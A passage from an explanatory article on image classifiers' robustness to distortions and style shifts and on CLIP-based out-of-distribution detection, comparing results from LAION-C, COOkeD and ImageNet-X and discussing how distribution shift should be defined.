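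| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
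| average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, beats the best person overall, although people do better on mosaics and glitches. If it has never seen these distortions, prior exposure can't fully explain its robustness to them, which limits how far the result on renditions extends. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of what current chat models can do.

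EVA-G is also far larger than the ResNet-50, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of web data. A high score also may not mean the model recognised the object. At the highest level of occlusion, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that some models use the background still visible. The models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's.

In another experiment, they trained a web-pretrained transformer on images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Most of these images therefore still contain enough information to classify them, and training on a distortion makes it much less difficult. Web-trained models may have adapted to blur and noise in the same way, since they see both during ordinary training.

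### Accuracy on the older sets

Scores on ImageNet-C have risen a lot since 2019, when a ResNet-50 classified about 39% of the images correctly. The 2025 comparison in *LAION-C* includes 40 models that score at least 60% on the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-R, the largest CLIP model that Averly and Chao tested reached 87.7%, compared with 36.2% for a ResNet-50.

*COOkeD* reports accuracy on OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, which mixes ordinary and shifted images. The last column gives the accuracy on the shifted images alone, calculated from the fact that 47.4% of the test images are ordinary.

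| Classifier (2025) | Ordinary photographs | Whole mixture | Shifted images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 48.8% | 30.4% |
| zero-shot CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 59.2% | 52.2% |
| linear layer on CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 61.9% | 50.5% |
| linear layer on CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.6% | 73.9% | 66.1% |

Zero-shot CLIP is slightly worse than the ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs and much better on shifted ones. The model in the third row uses the same CLIP image network as the second, but replaces the prompts with a linear layer trained on ImageNet photographs. This adds 7.6 points on ordinary photographs and subtracts 1.7 on shifted ones. The shifted sets have become easier, but even the largest model scores over 16 points lower on them than on ordinary photographs.

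The accuracies on shifted images are lower than the usual accuracies for ImageNet-R, probably in part because these classifiers had to choose among all 1,000 class names, and ImageNet-R covers only 200 of them.

### Do high detection scores survive on harder sets?

On the usual sets of new classes, detectors based on CLIP look close to perfect. The best version of CoOD averages an AUROC of 97.8% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. To find out how much of this success depends on easy test sets, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, built two harder ones:

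- ImageNet-X divides ImageNet's own 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 new. The split separates classes that share an immediate parent in WordNet, so the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is new. Both halves come from the same validation set, which leaves no difference in source or style for a detector to exploit.
- ImageNet-FS-X adds images from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and splits these by class in the same way.

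They tested nine CLIP-based detectors, and the AUROCs for five of them appear below. The easy sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the near sets are SSB-Hard and NINCO.

| Detector | Easy sets | Near sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
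| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

CoOp learns the wording of its prompts from 16 labelled photographs per class. NegLabel, CLIPN-A and NegPrompt also use prompts that stand for new classes.

All nine detectors score 90% to 95% on the easy sets, but only 67% to 81% on ImageNet-X and 62% to 75% on ImageNet-FS-X. The near sets also contain many known objects, so some of the low scores in that column are due to flaws in the test. ImageNet-X probably has a milder form of this problem, because a photograph with a "new" label may also show something from the known half.

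NegLabel ranks first on the easy sets but below MCM on ImageNet-X. It takes its extra prompts from the WordNet words least similar to the known classes. Those words should match images of a marsh or a cracked wall well, but they are unlikely to include another breed of dog. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop, from an average of 94.2% on the four borrowed sets to 76.3% on unfamiliar bird species, where NegLabel beat MCM by about a point.

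CLIP could probably name many of the new classes in ImageNet-X if the prompts included them, since zero-shot CLIP labels 67.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly when the prompts include all 1,000 class names. Detecting the new classes is difficult largely because the prompts include only half the names, and a new class such as Great Pyrenees matches some of the known dog breeds fairly well.

Adding input shift lowers every detector's score on ImageNet-X by 3.7 to 7.3 points. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds shifted images only to the known classes, so a detector that reacts to style makes systematic mistakes. ImageNet-FS-X adds them to both known and unknown classes, which removes that bias but still makes the two groups harder to tell apart. The detectors' ranking hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

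Noda and colleagues suggest that learning from ImageNet photographs makes a detector more sensitive to style, because the methods that do so lose more AUROC. Their results support this only weakly. Those methods lose 5.9 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the zero-shot methods, and the zero-shot method CLIPN-A loses the most.

*COOkeD* provides better evidence for the same idea. It compares three classifiers and an ensemble that averages their probabilities, both with and without shifted images among the images the detector should accept. All the AUROCs below use MSP as the detector.

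| Classifier | NINCO, ordinary | NINCO, shifted added | iNaturalist, ordinary | iNaturalist, shifted added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.7% | 63.9% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| linear layer on CLIP | 76.9% | 60.4% | 89.1% | 74.9% |
| zero-shot CLIP | 75.1% | 66.2% | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| all three combined | 82.2% | 68.1% | 93.0% | 83.8% |

When shifted images are added to the test, performance drops least for zero-shot CLIP and most for the linear layer on CLIP. Given one shifted image of a known class and one NINCO image, zero-shot CLIP gives the known-class image the higher score about 58% of the time. The linear layer does so about 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A web-trained network can therefore still fail to separate the two shifts when its last layer is trained only on ImageNet.

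Combining all three works best in each column, but web data doesn't guarantee a better detector. The ensemble averages 75.4% on the full-spectrum test with a larger CLIP model and a ResNet-50, while SCALE gets 76.8% with the ResNet-50 alone. The ensemble classifies more accurately, at 74.3% compared with 54.4%.

### Defining the shifts by permitted answers and measured failure

One way to keep the division is to define it without reference to the training data. Label-space shift would then mean that the true class is missing from the answers the task permits. Input-space shift would mean that a model does measurably worse on altered images than on ordinary images of the same classes.

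The first half of this proposal works well. Researchers can inspect the prompts, but often can't inspect the contents of a web-scale training set, and any answer from a list that lacks the true class is still wrong. Broad names need some care, since a prompt for "dog" covers the Great Pyrenees and one for "dalmatian" does not. A chat model that can answer in its own words has no list, so no class is new in this sense unless the user imposes a list, as Li, Klein and colleagues did when they told GPT-4o to choose exactly one of 16 categories.

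The training data still affects what a good detection score means. CLIP has probably seen every class in ImageNet-X, so the results don't show how it would treat an insect that nobody had photographed before. A detector for newly discovered species needs a test with classes that were absent from training.

For the second half, measuring failure is practical because it doesn't require access to the training data and reveals unfamiliar inputs that nobody thought to look for. In tests by Noda and colleagues, for example, zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 20.1% of satellite images covering 31 kinds of building and land use. None of the nine detectors scored above 57% at finding the held-out kinds. *COOkeD* calls this "zero-shot shift", where the images or classes lie outside what CLIP learned from the web.

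A model can fail for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Satellite categories may be hard to tell apart even for a model trained on them. The hardest mosaics in LAION-C have lost so much detail that even the transformer trained on mosaics got only 47.7% of them right. Li, Klein and colleagues also chose the distortion levels so that, at the highest level, either people or a standard transformer would do no better than chance. Low accuracy on LAION-C is therefore partly by design, and doesn't by itself show that the distortions are unfamiliar.

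A definition based on failure also makes it impossible to call a model robust to a shift, because if the model classifies sketches accurately, sketches are not a shift for it. The experiment on renditions needed the older definition because it compared models trained on drawings with one trained on very few. Measured accuracy is enough to decide whether to use CLIP on cartoons, but the contents of the training set still matter for predicting how it will handle a style that nobody has tested.
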